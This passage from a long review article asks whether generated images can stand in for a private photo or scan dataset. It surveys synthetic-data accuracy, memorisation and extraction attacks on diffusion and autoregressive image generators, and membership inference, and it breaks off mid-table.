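Lack of variety seems to matter more. The newer models tend to draw one large, centred object against a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real images that have a synthetic image close by, and found that accuracy rose with it. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), which compares methods for adding synthetic images to real ones, also attributes the differences in accuracy mainly to the variety of the synthetic images.

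Detailed prompts restored some variety. The researchers had a language model describe each real photograph and used the descriptions as prompts. This raised accuracy and helped the newest models most, but barely improved texture. A dataset holder could write such descriptions before deleting the photographs, but the descriptions would still record what the photographs showed, and some of the paper's examples describe people in detail.

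These models were trained on ImageNet photographs only if their makers had happened to collect them from the web, so the results are only indirect evidence about the proposal. Azizi and colleagues noted that Imagen, too, produced a very poor ImageNet training set from short prompts until they trained it on ImageNet. That training made Imagen useful for this purpose, but it also introduced the privacy risk by exposing the model to the photographs.

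### What the photographs themselves would have contributed

A generator can't contain more information about its training photographs than the photographs do. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) studied how much it loses. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection, so they could compare images generated for a task with real LAION-2B images whose captions or content matched the task's classes. They used each set to adapt CLIP, a model that links images with text, and tested it on five recognition tasks.

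Retrieved photographs matched or beat generated images on all five tasks. The gap was widest in telling aircraft models apart, where CLIP's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 real ones. Combining generated images with the retrieved photographs gave worse results than using the photographs alone.

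The generated aircraft looked like aircraft but often had the wrong number of engines or wheels in the wrong place. To find out whether such errors mattered more than blur and other artifacts, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. This introduced the artifacts but kept the engines in the right place. Even heavily processed photographs trained a better model than images generated from scratch, so wrong content accounts for a good part of the gap between training on real and generated images.

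Geng and colleagues note that retrieval is impossible where privacy rules block access to the original data, and that synthetic images remain valuable there. This is a reasonable argument for using synthetic images when a hospital cannot share its scans, but it is weaker for a laboratory that already has the photographs, since these results estimate how much it would lose by deleting them.

### Tasks where replacement has worked

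Results on simpler images are much better. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in only ten classes, a classifier trained on images from the best generator that Ravuri and Vinyals tested in 2019 reached 76.35% accuracy, against 92.58% with real images. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 91.0% with a diffusion model, against 92.5% with real images. Low resolution may be part of the reason. When Azizi and colleagues added synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels to real ones, accuracy was still rising at nine synthetic images per real one. They suggested that small photographs give a classifier less information, which leaves synthetic images more room to help.

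Generated images can also replace real ones in narrow scientific tasks. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) describes a program that outlines microtubules, thin protein filaments inside cells. Trained only on diffusion images, it did as well on real microscope images as a program trained on real ones, and its results varied less from one set of recordings to another. These images contain one kind of object, and the generator draws each one to fit a given outline, so it is already labeled.

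Skin photographs and cell images do not resemble ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and cluttered scenes. Someone who holds such images has more reason to hope that generated ones can replace them than someone who holds general web pictures, but would still need real images to test the replacements.

### Uses of a dataset beyond training

Generated images work least well for testing. Qwen-Image's classifier scored 97.9% on Qwen-Image's pictures but 9.9% on photographs, so a laboratory that had deleted every photograph would have thought the classifier nearly perfect. Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case. They had four current generators recreate photographs from eight ImageNet classes, then trained a classifier with correct labels on the synthetic images and reversed labels on the real ones. It misclassified about 0.5% of the synthetic images and 99.25% of the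 real ones.

Normal training would almost never produce such a classifier. When the same researchers trained 90 ordinary networks on synthetic images alone, those that did better on synthetic test images usually did better on real ones. A synthetic test set may therefore be useful for ranking models trained on one generator's images, but not for measuring their accuracy on real images or for choosing between generators.

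Some researchers use synthetic test sets. *GenSyn10* (2026) offers one as a substitute for the CIFAR-10 test set because a classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images scores 96.86% on it. That score shows the images are recognisable, but this is the easier test to pass. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs handle synthetic images well even when classifiers trained on synthetic images do poorly on photographs. In *CytoDiff* (2025), a study of blood cells, some classes had as few as 16 real images, so the test sets included synthetic ones, and the paper acknowledges that this partly explains its good results.

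A dataset holder could keep only the test photographs, which for ImageNet would mean storing 150,000 images instead of 1.4 million. If faces are as common in the test photographs as in the whole collection, about 25,000 of them would still show a face.

Researchers can relabel synthetic images, but they learn less from doing so than from relabelling the originals. Yang and colleagues could add face boxes to ImageNet years after its release because the photographs were still available. Researchers could draw boxes on synthetic images too, but without the originals they could not correct a mislabelled photograph that the generator had already learned from. They also could not add facts from outside the picture, such as what a patient's scan turned out to mean, because a synthetic patient has no later history.

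Errors and bias are also harder to trace without the original photographs. If a classifier fails on some group of people, an investigator can search the photographs for the cause. With synthetic images alone, the investigator cannot tell whether the bias came from the photographs, the generator's earlier training or its tendency to produce typical scenes. Sariyildiz and colleagues warn that the resulting lack of variety reinforces stereotypes. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) describe a related problem they encountered while evaluating face recognition with synthetic faces. Generating faces of under-represented groups can make a dataset look diverse without capturing how people in those groups actually look, a practice they call "diversity-washing".

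Generators reproduce rare cases less well because they have few examples of them to learn from and, as the coverage results suggest, tend to produce typical images. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. *Data Safety* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10, in which classifiers trained on synthetic images had similar accuracy to those trained on real images but differed significantly on measures sensitive to uneven performance across classes.

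Repeating an old experiment requires the old images, because even new photographs can give different results. Sariyildiz and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet's original validation photographs but 71.1% on ImageNet-v2, a second test set that researchers collected by imitating the original procedure. A holder who keeps the generator and its random numbers can recreate the same synthetic images for future work, but cannot use them to check a result published on the original photographs.

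Replacing the photographs with a generator also makes it harder to tell a person whether they are in the dataset. A holder with the photographs can search for a matching face, file name or web address and delete any matches. With only a generator, the holder can produce thousands of images and look for a resemblance, but finding none would not show that the person was absent from the dataset. Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data makes it easier to get round people's consent because it separates data from the people it came from.

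## Memorisation: when a generator reproduces its training images

Premise 3 of the proposal is that the generator does not reveal who was in the photographs. The most obvious way this premise can fail is memorisation, a generator's ability to reproduce a training image exactly or almost exactly. Recovering such images from a finished generator is called extraction, and deleting the original photographs does not prevent it.

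### What counts as a copy

Generated images rarely match a training image pixel for pixel, so researchers set a threshold. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took two images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and measured the distance between them as

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counts a training image as extracted if a procedure that was not given the image can get the model to produce a copy within a pixel distance of 0.15. For scale, re-saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clear likeness, but it was more than 0.3 from every training image, so it did not count as extracted.

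A fixed distance threshold is unreliable for tiny images. In CIFAR-10, different pictures of blue sky can lie within 0.05 of each other, so Nasr and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the next 50 nearest. Other researchers compare only the nearest and second-nearest training images, or use a copy detector, a neural network that scores whether one image is an altered version of another. Because these methods differ, counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

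Overfitting is a separate problem from memorisation. A model overfits when it does better on its training images than on new ones, and the usual check is whether its error on held-out images starts to rise. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on small subsets of ImageNet until most of them produced nothing but copies. The error on held-out images fell the whole time, so the usual check would have missed complete memorisation.

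Copying a style does not count as memorisation either, because the output resembles a body of work without matching any one picture. The threshold also leaves out the Obama portrait, although a private person might object just as strongly to a model that can draw new pictures of their face.

Nor does a fact about a group count. A generator trained on a hospital's skin photographs may show that most of the patients were elderly, but it would show the same if any one of them had stayed out of the data. Sule and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. They compare how likely the generator is to produce image $x_i$ when trained with it and without it:

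$$m(x_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{with}}(x_i)-\log p_{\text{without}}(x_i)\big].$$

The memorisation value is near zero for a picture the generator would have produced without training on it. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the generator without each photograph in turn, so extraction studies use distances between images instead.

### Extraction from diffusion models

The first large result came from Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues searched its training set for near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all. A model generating new pictures produces a different one each time, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and checked for a matching training image.

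The distance rule identified 94 copies. The paper reports that inspecting the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye raised the total to 109, but it also says this inspection added 13, which would make 107. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. The total is a poor measure of how much Stable Diffusion has memorised overall, because the search covered only the images most likely to be memorised.

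"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (Carlini et al., 2023) measures memorisation on CIFAR-10, a dataset small enough to compare every output with every training image. Sixteen diffusion models were each trained on a random half of the photographs, and together they generated about a million pictures. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

They then drew a million images from each of several ready-made CIFAR-10 generators. Two diffusion models produced copies of 232 and 301 training images, and five GANs produced between 49 and 150. The best GAN copied half as many photographs as the best diffusion model, at the same FID of 2.9. Keeping the photographs away from a GAN's generator during training therefore helps, but it does not prevent copying. Diffusion models and GANs also tended to memorise the same pictures, so some photographs are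 evidently more exposed than others, whichever generator the holder chooses. A GAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 memorised 361 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models memorised, compared with about ten expected by chance.

Later attacks need much less computation than the one that generated 175 million images to find about a hundred copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched that attack with several orders of magnitude less, extracting training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were what he calls template copies, which reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it, so a detector has to mask the varying part to recognise them.

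Both attacks used captions, but Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, needed no captions, prompts or training images. They took an arbitrary picture, added noise until little of the picture remained, let the model remove the noise, and fed the result back in, thousands of times. Most pictures keep changing from round to round, but the process can return repeatedly to a memorised one. In one run of 10,000 rounds on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the output settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, and later on a room with a white couch. Both are stock scenes into which online shops paste different artworks, and earlier researchers had already traced them to duplicated training images.

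The other images that Sharma and Martiniani recovered from Stable Diffusion include stock photographs, watermarks and fragments of web pages, which appear many times online. Their results therefore do not yet show that an attacker can extract an image that appeared only once. However, their method works without the captions, so a dataset holder cannot rely on attackers not knowing them. The attacker must be able to control how much noise the model adds and removes, which anyone who downloads a diffusion model can do.

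### ImageNet photographs in autoregressive models

The evidence closest to the proposal comes from generators trained on ImageNet. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked three families of image generator, VAR, RAR and MAR, that other researchers had trained on the dataset's 1.28 million photographs. These models build a picture from codes called tokens. The attack relies on a behaviour known from language models, which often complete a memorised passage correctly when given its opening.

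Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the training photographs through each model and measured how well it predicted their tokens. They kept the five best-predicted photographs in every class, 5,000 per model. They then gave the model the first few tokens of each candidate and let it generate the rest. They counted a photograph as extracted if a copy detector gave the generated image and the original a similarity score of 0.75 or more.

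| Model | Parameters | Tokens supplied | Photographs extracted | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 2.1 billion | 30 | 698 | 0.05% |
| RAR-XXL | 1.5 billion | 30 | 36 | 0.003% |
| MAR-H | 0.9 billion | 5 | 5 | 0.0004% |

These are the largest versions of each model, and the same attack extracted nothing from the smaller ones. For RAR, 30 tokens are about an eighth of the image. VAR generates images from coarse to fine, so its first tokens represent a very blurry thumbnail of the whole image.

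The counts may overstate or understate the risk. An outsider could not repeat the attack as it stands, because it used the full training photographs to choose candidates and started each generation from part of the real photograph. Kowalczuk and colleagues call the counts an upper bound on what their method can extract. With longer openings, the models also began to reproduce validation photographs they had never trained on, so a match no longer proved memorisation. But the researchers tested only 5,000 candidates, 0.4% of the training set, and extracted 14% of those from VAR-d30. The model may well have memorised others that ranked sixth or lower in their class. It also reproduced at least one photograph from the class label alone, so an ordinary user could have received that photograph by asking for its class.

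The 698 reproduced photographs are about one in 1,800 of the images in ImageNet. If faces are as common among them as in the whole dataset, where 17% of images contain one, about 120 of them show somebody's face. The low average rate does not protect those people, because the generator reproduces their own pictures, and they cannot know beforehand that it will. If a hospital replaced as many scans as ImageNet has images with a generator that leaked at the same rate, it would expose about 700 patients.

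### Why completing an image is a weak point

An autoregressive model is trained to continue an image from its earlier tokens, so an attacker can supply the first tokens and let the model generate the rest. Once those tokens match only one training photograph, each correct token makes the next easier to predict. A diffusion model starts from noise across the whole image, and the attacker normally has only a label or a prompt to steer it.

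The two kinds of model are also trained differently. In one pass over a photograph, RAR is trained on 256 predictions, each from a different set of known tokens, while a diffusion model is trained on a single noisy version. Most autoregressive models also output a probability for each token, which an attacker can use to estimate how familiar the picture is to the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues' membership results, covered in the next section, are consistent with this. MAR, the exception, produces its tokens with a small diffusion model and outputs no such probabilities, and it leaked least.

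Design may not explain the whole gap. The largest autoregressive models were two to three times the size of the diffusion models in the comparison. Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared their 698 photographs from 5,000 attempts with 50 from 175 million in the Stable Diffusion study, but the 50 includes only those that Nasr and colleagues identified before the first false alarm, out of a total of 94 or 109. That attack never supplied part of the image. In a separate test, Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had diffusion models fill it in. The models restored pictures from their training data much more accurately than other pictures. A partial image therefore helps against diffusion models as well, though nobody has run the same completion attack on both kinds of model at ImageNet's scale.

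### Duplicates and typical pictures

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorisation. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion appeared there at least 100 times. The search favoured duplicated images, so this result overstates the role of repetition. However, even 100 copies of an image make up only about one in a million of the training images.

Removing duplicates from the training set reduces copying but does not prevent it. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the number of copied images fell by only 23%, from 1,280 to 986. Webster found template copies even in the output of systems whose makers had removed duplicates. A filter that compares whole pictures may well keep a hundred shop images that show the same room and differ only in the painting on its wall.

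Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings, built from a fixed set of rules much as a scene consists of objects and objects of parts. The models copied strings made of common parts first, and data with more rare parts delayed memorisation. Diffusion models trained on images showed the same preference. A photograph can therefore be unique as a whole and still be at risk because everything in it is typical.

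They also found a stage before outright copying, in which the model produces few exact copies but repeats familiar parts too often. To measure this partial memorisation, they compare the share of generated pieces that occur in the training data, $P$, with the share that fair sampling would give, $f$:

$$\lambda=\frac{P-f}{1-f}.$$

If the training data contain 20% of all valid combinations and 60% of the generated combinations appear in the training data, $\lambda$ is 0.5, as if the model copied half the time. A test for whole copies alone would not detect this.

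Other results seem to put unusual pictures at greatest risk, but the studies behind them did not track which images a model copies first. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set and succeeded with three, each of which appeared there only once. They also extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images, nearly four times the rate for the unusual ones. Many of the photographs extracted from the autoregressive models have odd backgrounds for their class, and an odd background in the opening probably helps to single out one photograph. Typical pictures may be copied earlier and odd ones may be easier to extract, so people cannot count on being safe in either kind.

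### Model size, data size and training time

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025) studied why large diffusion models often avoid copying their training images even though their training objective rewards it. They trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, and tracked image quality and copying throughout training.

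Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces in the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per face, which is near step 300,000 with 1,000 faces and near step 3 million with 10,000. Between the first good images and the first copies, there is a window in which the model makes good images without copying. This window grows linearly with the size of the dataset. By these figures, it disappears at roughly 330 faces, where copying starts as soon as the images become good.

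Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so that every model had trained on each of its images equally often. Larger datasets still delayed copying in proportion to their size, so the delay can't be explained only by each picture coming up less often. They favour the explanation that a network first learns the smooth, broad pattern that all the faces share, and only much later the sharp detail of individual pictures.

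Sule and colleagues' results on colour ImageNet photographs fit the same rule fairly well. By about a million steps, their models trained on 128 to 2,048 photographs all produced only copies, while the model trained on 4,096 did not. At 300 steps per photograph, that model would begin copying at about 1.2 million steps.

Larger networks learn and memorise faster. Doubling the width of Bonnaire and colleagues' network roughly halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time it took to start copying its training images. This agrees with the ImageNet attack, where only the largest models leaked training images. One of these, VAR-d30, has more than 1,600 parameters per training image.

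Captions also affect copying, at least in older text-to-image models. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) traced much of Stable Diffusion v1.4's copying to how it handles short prompts. The model takes text of a fixed length, 77 tokens, and fills the empty places by repeating the marker that ends the text. That marker carries a summary of the whole prompt, so a short prompt supplies the same summary more than 30 times. When Kim and No removed the prompt's own words and kept the repeated summaries, the model drew nearly the same pictures. Version 2.1 fills the empty places differently, and exact copying largely disappeared. There is no comparable study of newer models.

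### Whether a large dataset is enough

The rule of 300 steps per image suggests that a large dataset prevents memorisation. For all of ImageNet, it predicts that copying begins at about 384 million steps, while the longest-trained diffusion model in Kowalczuk and colleagues' comparison was trained for 7 million. This estimate extends a result on tiny greyscale faces to a dataset forty times larger and to far larger networks, which memorise sooner, but the margin is wide. Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion and found none, which is consistent with the rule.

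Large datasets have not prevented copying, however. Stable Diffusion's training set is more than a hundred times the size of ImageNet, but it contains enough repeated images that the model still reproduces some of them. Imagen memorised images that appeared only once in its training set, and VAR-d30 reproduced hundreds of the 1.28 million photographs it was trained on. Developers also enlarge their models along with their data, which offsets part of the protection that more data provides. A dataset is large or small only relative to the size of the model and the length of training, and bigger models and longer training, which improve image quality, also raise the risk of memorisation. Nobody has reliably measured memorisation in the newest autoregressive models, because their developers do not fully disclose the training data.

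Many of the holders who most need the proposal do not have a large dataset. A hospital may have a few hundred scans of a rare disease, which is close to the size at which Bonnaire and colleagues' window closes.

### Patient scans and the problem of finding copies

Generators can memorise a large share of the medical images they are trained on. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dar and colleagues of generators trained on several kinds of scan. The study identified more than 37% of patient records as memorised and found that nearly 70% of the generated images were copies of patient data. A scan with no name on it can still identify someone. Earlier work cited in the same paper matched brain scans to individuals with 100% accuracy from anatomy alone.

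Such copies are harder to find in brain scans than in photographs, because brains look broadly alike and a copy may be slightly rotated or have different contrast. Scardace and colleagues built a detector for brain scans, DeepSSIM++, which learns to score how well the anatomy in two images corresponds without aligning them first. They had three experts label 8,780 pairs of real and generated scans, then compared detectors by the share of exact copies each found when it wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs.

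| Detector | Aligned scans | Slightly altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose copy detector (SSCD) | 54% | 28% |
| Direct structural comparison (SSIM) | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 94% | 91% |

Kowalczuk and colleagues used the same general-purpose detector on ImageNet. A hospital that used it and found few copies could easily have missed most of the copies. The experiment does not show how often hospital generators copy, because Scardace and colleagues deliberately made theirs memorise by duplicating scans up to 15 times, training for longer than usual and giving every scan its own text description. They also tuned the detector's thresholds on brain scans, and other organs would need new thresholds.

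All three detectors compare generated images with the originals, so a holder who intends to delete the originals has to search for copies first. If someone later invents a better attack or detector, the holder can't repeat the search, and nobody can settle whether a suspicious image matches a real patient.

### Defences without a guarantee

Besides removing duplicates, a holder can stop training before copying starts. Stopping within the window Bonnaire and colleagues identified does not reduce image quality, but the holder has to know when the window ends. Held-out error is an unreliable guide, since it rose before copying began in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments and never rose in Sule and colleagues' ImageNet runs. Sule and colleagues propose watching curvature instead, which measures how sharply the model's error changes when a picture changes slightly. Curvature on training and held-out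 images moved together at first and separated as copying set in. It can warn that the model as a whole is starting to copy, but Sule and colleagues could not use it to identify which photographs the model would copy most. A model stopped just before it copies whole pictures may already be repeating parts of them, as the work on partial memorisation found.

Other defences act while the generator is making an image. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 takes abnormally large denoising steps when it is about to reproduce a training image. They measured the normal range of step sizes on about 50 ordinary generations and brought any step outside that range back into it. This reduced copying to 0.0% and added about a hundredth of a second per image. Kim and No greatly reduced copying by filling the empty places in a prompt with exclamation marks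 and blanking the end marker. Results were much weaker for autoregressive models. Kowalczuk and colleagues added random noise to VAR-d30's predictions, but could protect only 93 of the 698 photographs before image quality suffered badly.

These measures suit a holder who keeps the generator on a server and controls every step. They offer little protection if the holder gives the generator to someone else, because the recipient can switch them off and the memorised photographs are still in the weights. A holder who releases only synthetic images can first discard any that are too close to an original. Recipients cannot undo this filtering, but it removes only the copies that the detector finds. A later section discusses whether a model that can reproduce photographs legally contains them.

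A good score also applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. Huang and colleagues attribute the oversized steps to a memorised prompt's influence on the model, and their defence checks for that influence. Cyclic denoising works on the same version of Stable Diffusion without a prompt, so the signal their defence relies on may never appear.

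## Membership inference: detecting that a photograph was used

A photograph can leave traces in a generator that never reproduces it. In membership inference, unlike extraction, the attacker already has the photograph and wants to know whether the generator was trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) gives the example of a face in a shop's training set, which shows that the person visited the shop. The 924 skin photographs in the survey by Chung and colleagues all show skin cancers, so learning that someone's photograph is among them reveals a cancer diagnosis.

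### How an attack tells members from non-members

Researchers call the images in a training set members and all others non-members. An attack gives each candidate image a score and flags it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's error on the image, since training lowers that error for members. But an image that is easy for any model, such as a plain blue sky, will produce a low error whether or not the holder trained on it.

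The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many models of their own, half with the candidate image and half without it, and records how confident each one is in the image's correct label. The two sets of confidences give two bell curves, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variances $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$. The attacker then measures the target model's confidence $c$ and compares how well each curve explains it:

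$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(c;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(c;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

A large $\Lambda$ means the image was probably a member.

Few attackers could afford to train dozens of copies of a large generator. For autoregressive models there is a cheaper comparison, because these models can usually estimate an image's probability both with its class label and without it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ICAS*, add up the difference over all the pieces $x_i$ of the image:

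$$\text{Score}(x,c)=\sum_i\big[\log p(x_i\mid c)-\log p(x_i)\big],$$

where $c$ is now the label. Knowing the label helps the model more with pictures from its training set than with new ones. A few pieces of a new picture may still score high by chance, so Yu and colleagues give more weight to the low-scoring pieces.

### Detection rates on ImageNet

Kowalczuk and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on the ImageNet generators from their extraction study. They took 10,000 training photographs as members and 10,000 validation photographs as non-members. They then measured the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, meaning the share of members an attack detects when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Random guessing would score 1%. Yu and colleagues ran their own attack on the same family of models with 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members, and allowed a 5% false-positive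 rate.

| Model | Parameters | Detected at 1% false positives (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | Detected at 5% false positives (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 | 0.3 billion | 3.05% | 14.17% |
| VAR-d20 | 0.6 billion | 9.26% | 34.94% |
| VAR-d24 | 1.0 billion | 25.39% | 78.24% |
| VAR-d30 | 2.1 billion | 94.57% | 99.97% |

Kowalczuk and colleagues could not extract any training photographs from VAR-d24, but they detected a quarter of them. From VAR-d30, they extracted about one training photograph in 1,800 and detected nearly all of the training photographs. Detection is easier because an attacker needs only a small, consistent difference in the model's probabilities, whereas extraction requires getting the whole picture out of the model.

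Diffusion models leaked much less. The highest rate among eight trained on ImageNet was 6.38%, for SiT-XL/2. Part of the gap between this and VAR-d30's 94.57% comes from size, because VAR-d30 has three times as many parameters. VAR-d20, which is slightly smaller than SiT-XL/2, had a rate of 9.26%. The gap is wide again at about a billion parameters, where the rate was 25.39% for VAR-d24 and about 1% for the largest diffusion model.

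The attacks also differed, since each exploited features of its own kind of model. To remove this difference, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran one simple error-based attack on every model. It detected 4.95% of VAR-d30's members and about 1% of the diffusion models' members, the latter no better than guessing. With the same attack, autoregressive models still leaked more, but about five times as much, not the fifteen times that the tailored attacks had suggested.

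A low detection rate may only mean that the attack was poor. The best attack borrowed from language models detected 16.68% of VAR-d30's training images, while a tailored attack detected 94.57%. The conference version of the paper by Kowalczuk and colleagues reported 86.38% for the tailored attack, because a setting in the model's code had dropped the class label for about a tenth of the images. They corrected this in February 2026.

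Diffusion models also leak more membership information when their training sets are small. In *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, Li, Chen and Fan (2025) trained diffusion models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their attack adds a little noise to a candidate image and measures how closely the model's noise predictions agree over five successive steps, since they agree more for members of the training set. It detected 28.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A hospital training on a few thousand scans should not expect detection rates as low as those for the ImageNet diffusion models.

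### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Li and colleagues' attack had an average accuracy of about 90% when half the candidates were members, but real attackers seldom have such an even mix. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members and the attack errs equally often on both groups, it flags about 90 members and nearly 1,000 non-members, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, and the attack has true-positive rate $T$ and false-positive rate $F$, the share of flagged images that really are members is

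$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

At a 1% false positive rate on ImageNet, again with 100 members among 10,000 candidates, the attack wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Against VAR-d30 it also flags about 95 members, so about 49% of flagged images are members. Against SiT-XL/2 it flags only about 6 members, so about 6% of flagged images are members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the experiments, those shares would be 99% and 86%.

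Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its average accuracy would be 50.25%, almost the same as tossing a coin, but the attacker would know for certain that the photographs of that 1% were used. Measuring the attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate would reveal the leak.

### Detecting a whole dataset

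Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many photographs to test whether a holder trained on a particular collection. It can work even when an attack reveals little about any one photograph. Kowalczuk and colleagues scored a sample of suspected members and a sample of known non-members, then used a standard statistical test to check whether the suspected members scored higher on average. They counted how many images the test needed to reach significance at the 1% level.

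VAR-d30 needed 4 images, and the diffusion models needed between 200 and 4,000. Even VAR-d16 needed 100, although the attack on single photographs detected only 3% for that model.

Deleting the originals therefore does not hide that the holder used them, which could help the people in the photographs. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe an artist who suspects that a company trained a model on the artist's work and gives a few pieces to an arbiter, who tests the model. The arbiter needs the model's errors or probabilities, so the company would have to grant access or have published the model.

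### Whether members and non-members differ in other ways

All these tests depend on members and non-members differing only in whether they were used in training. If they differ in some other way, an attack can succeed by recognising which collection a picture came from. Li and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion has this weakness because they took members from LAION and non-members from COCO, a separate research dataset. An attack could do well on that test without using any information from the model about its training. Their CIFAR-10 result does not have this problem, because they split a single dataset at random.

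In the ImageNet tests, the training and validation photographs come from the same collection, but nobody assigned them at random for these experiments, and Yu and colleagues used the first 50 training images of each class. The results suggest that any difference between the two groups matters little. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran their simple attack on every model with the same photographs, and it did no better than guessing against the diffusion models. If the photographs themselves had made the groups easy to tell apart, the attack should have worked there too.

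A cleaner design is to train many models and randomly assign images to each one. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, did this with 500 CIFAR-10 images, training 32 models for each method they tested. Each image was in the training data for 16 models and left out for the other 16, so any peculiarity of an image appears equally among members and non-members. Repeating this with a two-billion-parameter generator would mean training it dozens of times.

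### Which release gives the least away

The holder can release the generator, its images or a classifier trained on those images. The ImageNet attacks apply when the generator is released, because they need its errors or probabilities. Chung and colleagues compared releasing the images with releasing the classifier, using small sets of celebrity faces (CelebA), skin cancers (Fitzpatrick17k) and chest X-rays (CheXpert). They did not attack the generators, because most attacks on generators suit only one type of model.

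The attack on the images measured how similar a candidate photograph was to its closest matches in the whole synthetic set. The attack on the classifier used the classifier's error on the candidate. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate when the generator was Stable Diffusion adapted with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Photographs | Attack on the images | Attack on the classifier |
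|---|---|---|
| Faces | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Skin cancers | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 40.6% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the safer release depends on the dataset. Faces differ from one another, so a synthetic face that repeats someone's features is easy to match, while X-rays look broadly alike, which makes a close match less informative.

The X-ray images are no safer than the classifier, because anyone who holds them can train a similar classifier and attack it. They probably expose patients at least as much as the 40.6% suggests.

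The skin results are also less reassuring than they look, because an ordinary classifier trained on the real photographs leaked 5.6%, barely more than the 4.4% for the synthetic route. The set has only 924 photographs, so 1% of the non-members is fewer than ten images, and a few lucky guesses could account for the difference.

### Training on substitutes without a guarantee

Zhao and Zhang tested four ways of training a classifier on a substitute for the private photographs, none of which has a formal privacy guarantee. They attacked only the finished classifier.

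- **Coreset selection** keeps a subset of the real photographs, here 20,000 of them.
- **Dataset distillation**, also called dataset condensation, adjusts the pixels of a small set of images until training on them has nearly the same effect as training on the originals.
- **Data-free distillation** trains a "teacher" classifier on the photographs, then trains a "student" on generated images using the teacher's predictions.
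- **Diffusion** fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the photographs and replaces each one with a generated version.

The 500 test images had deliberately wrong labels. A classifier can fit a wrong label only by memorising that image, so these images represent the people most at risk. Zhao and Zhang allowed only 0.1% false positives. For comparison, they used DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds random noise.

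| Training method | Accuracy | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
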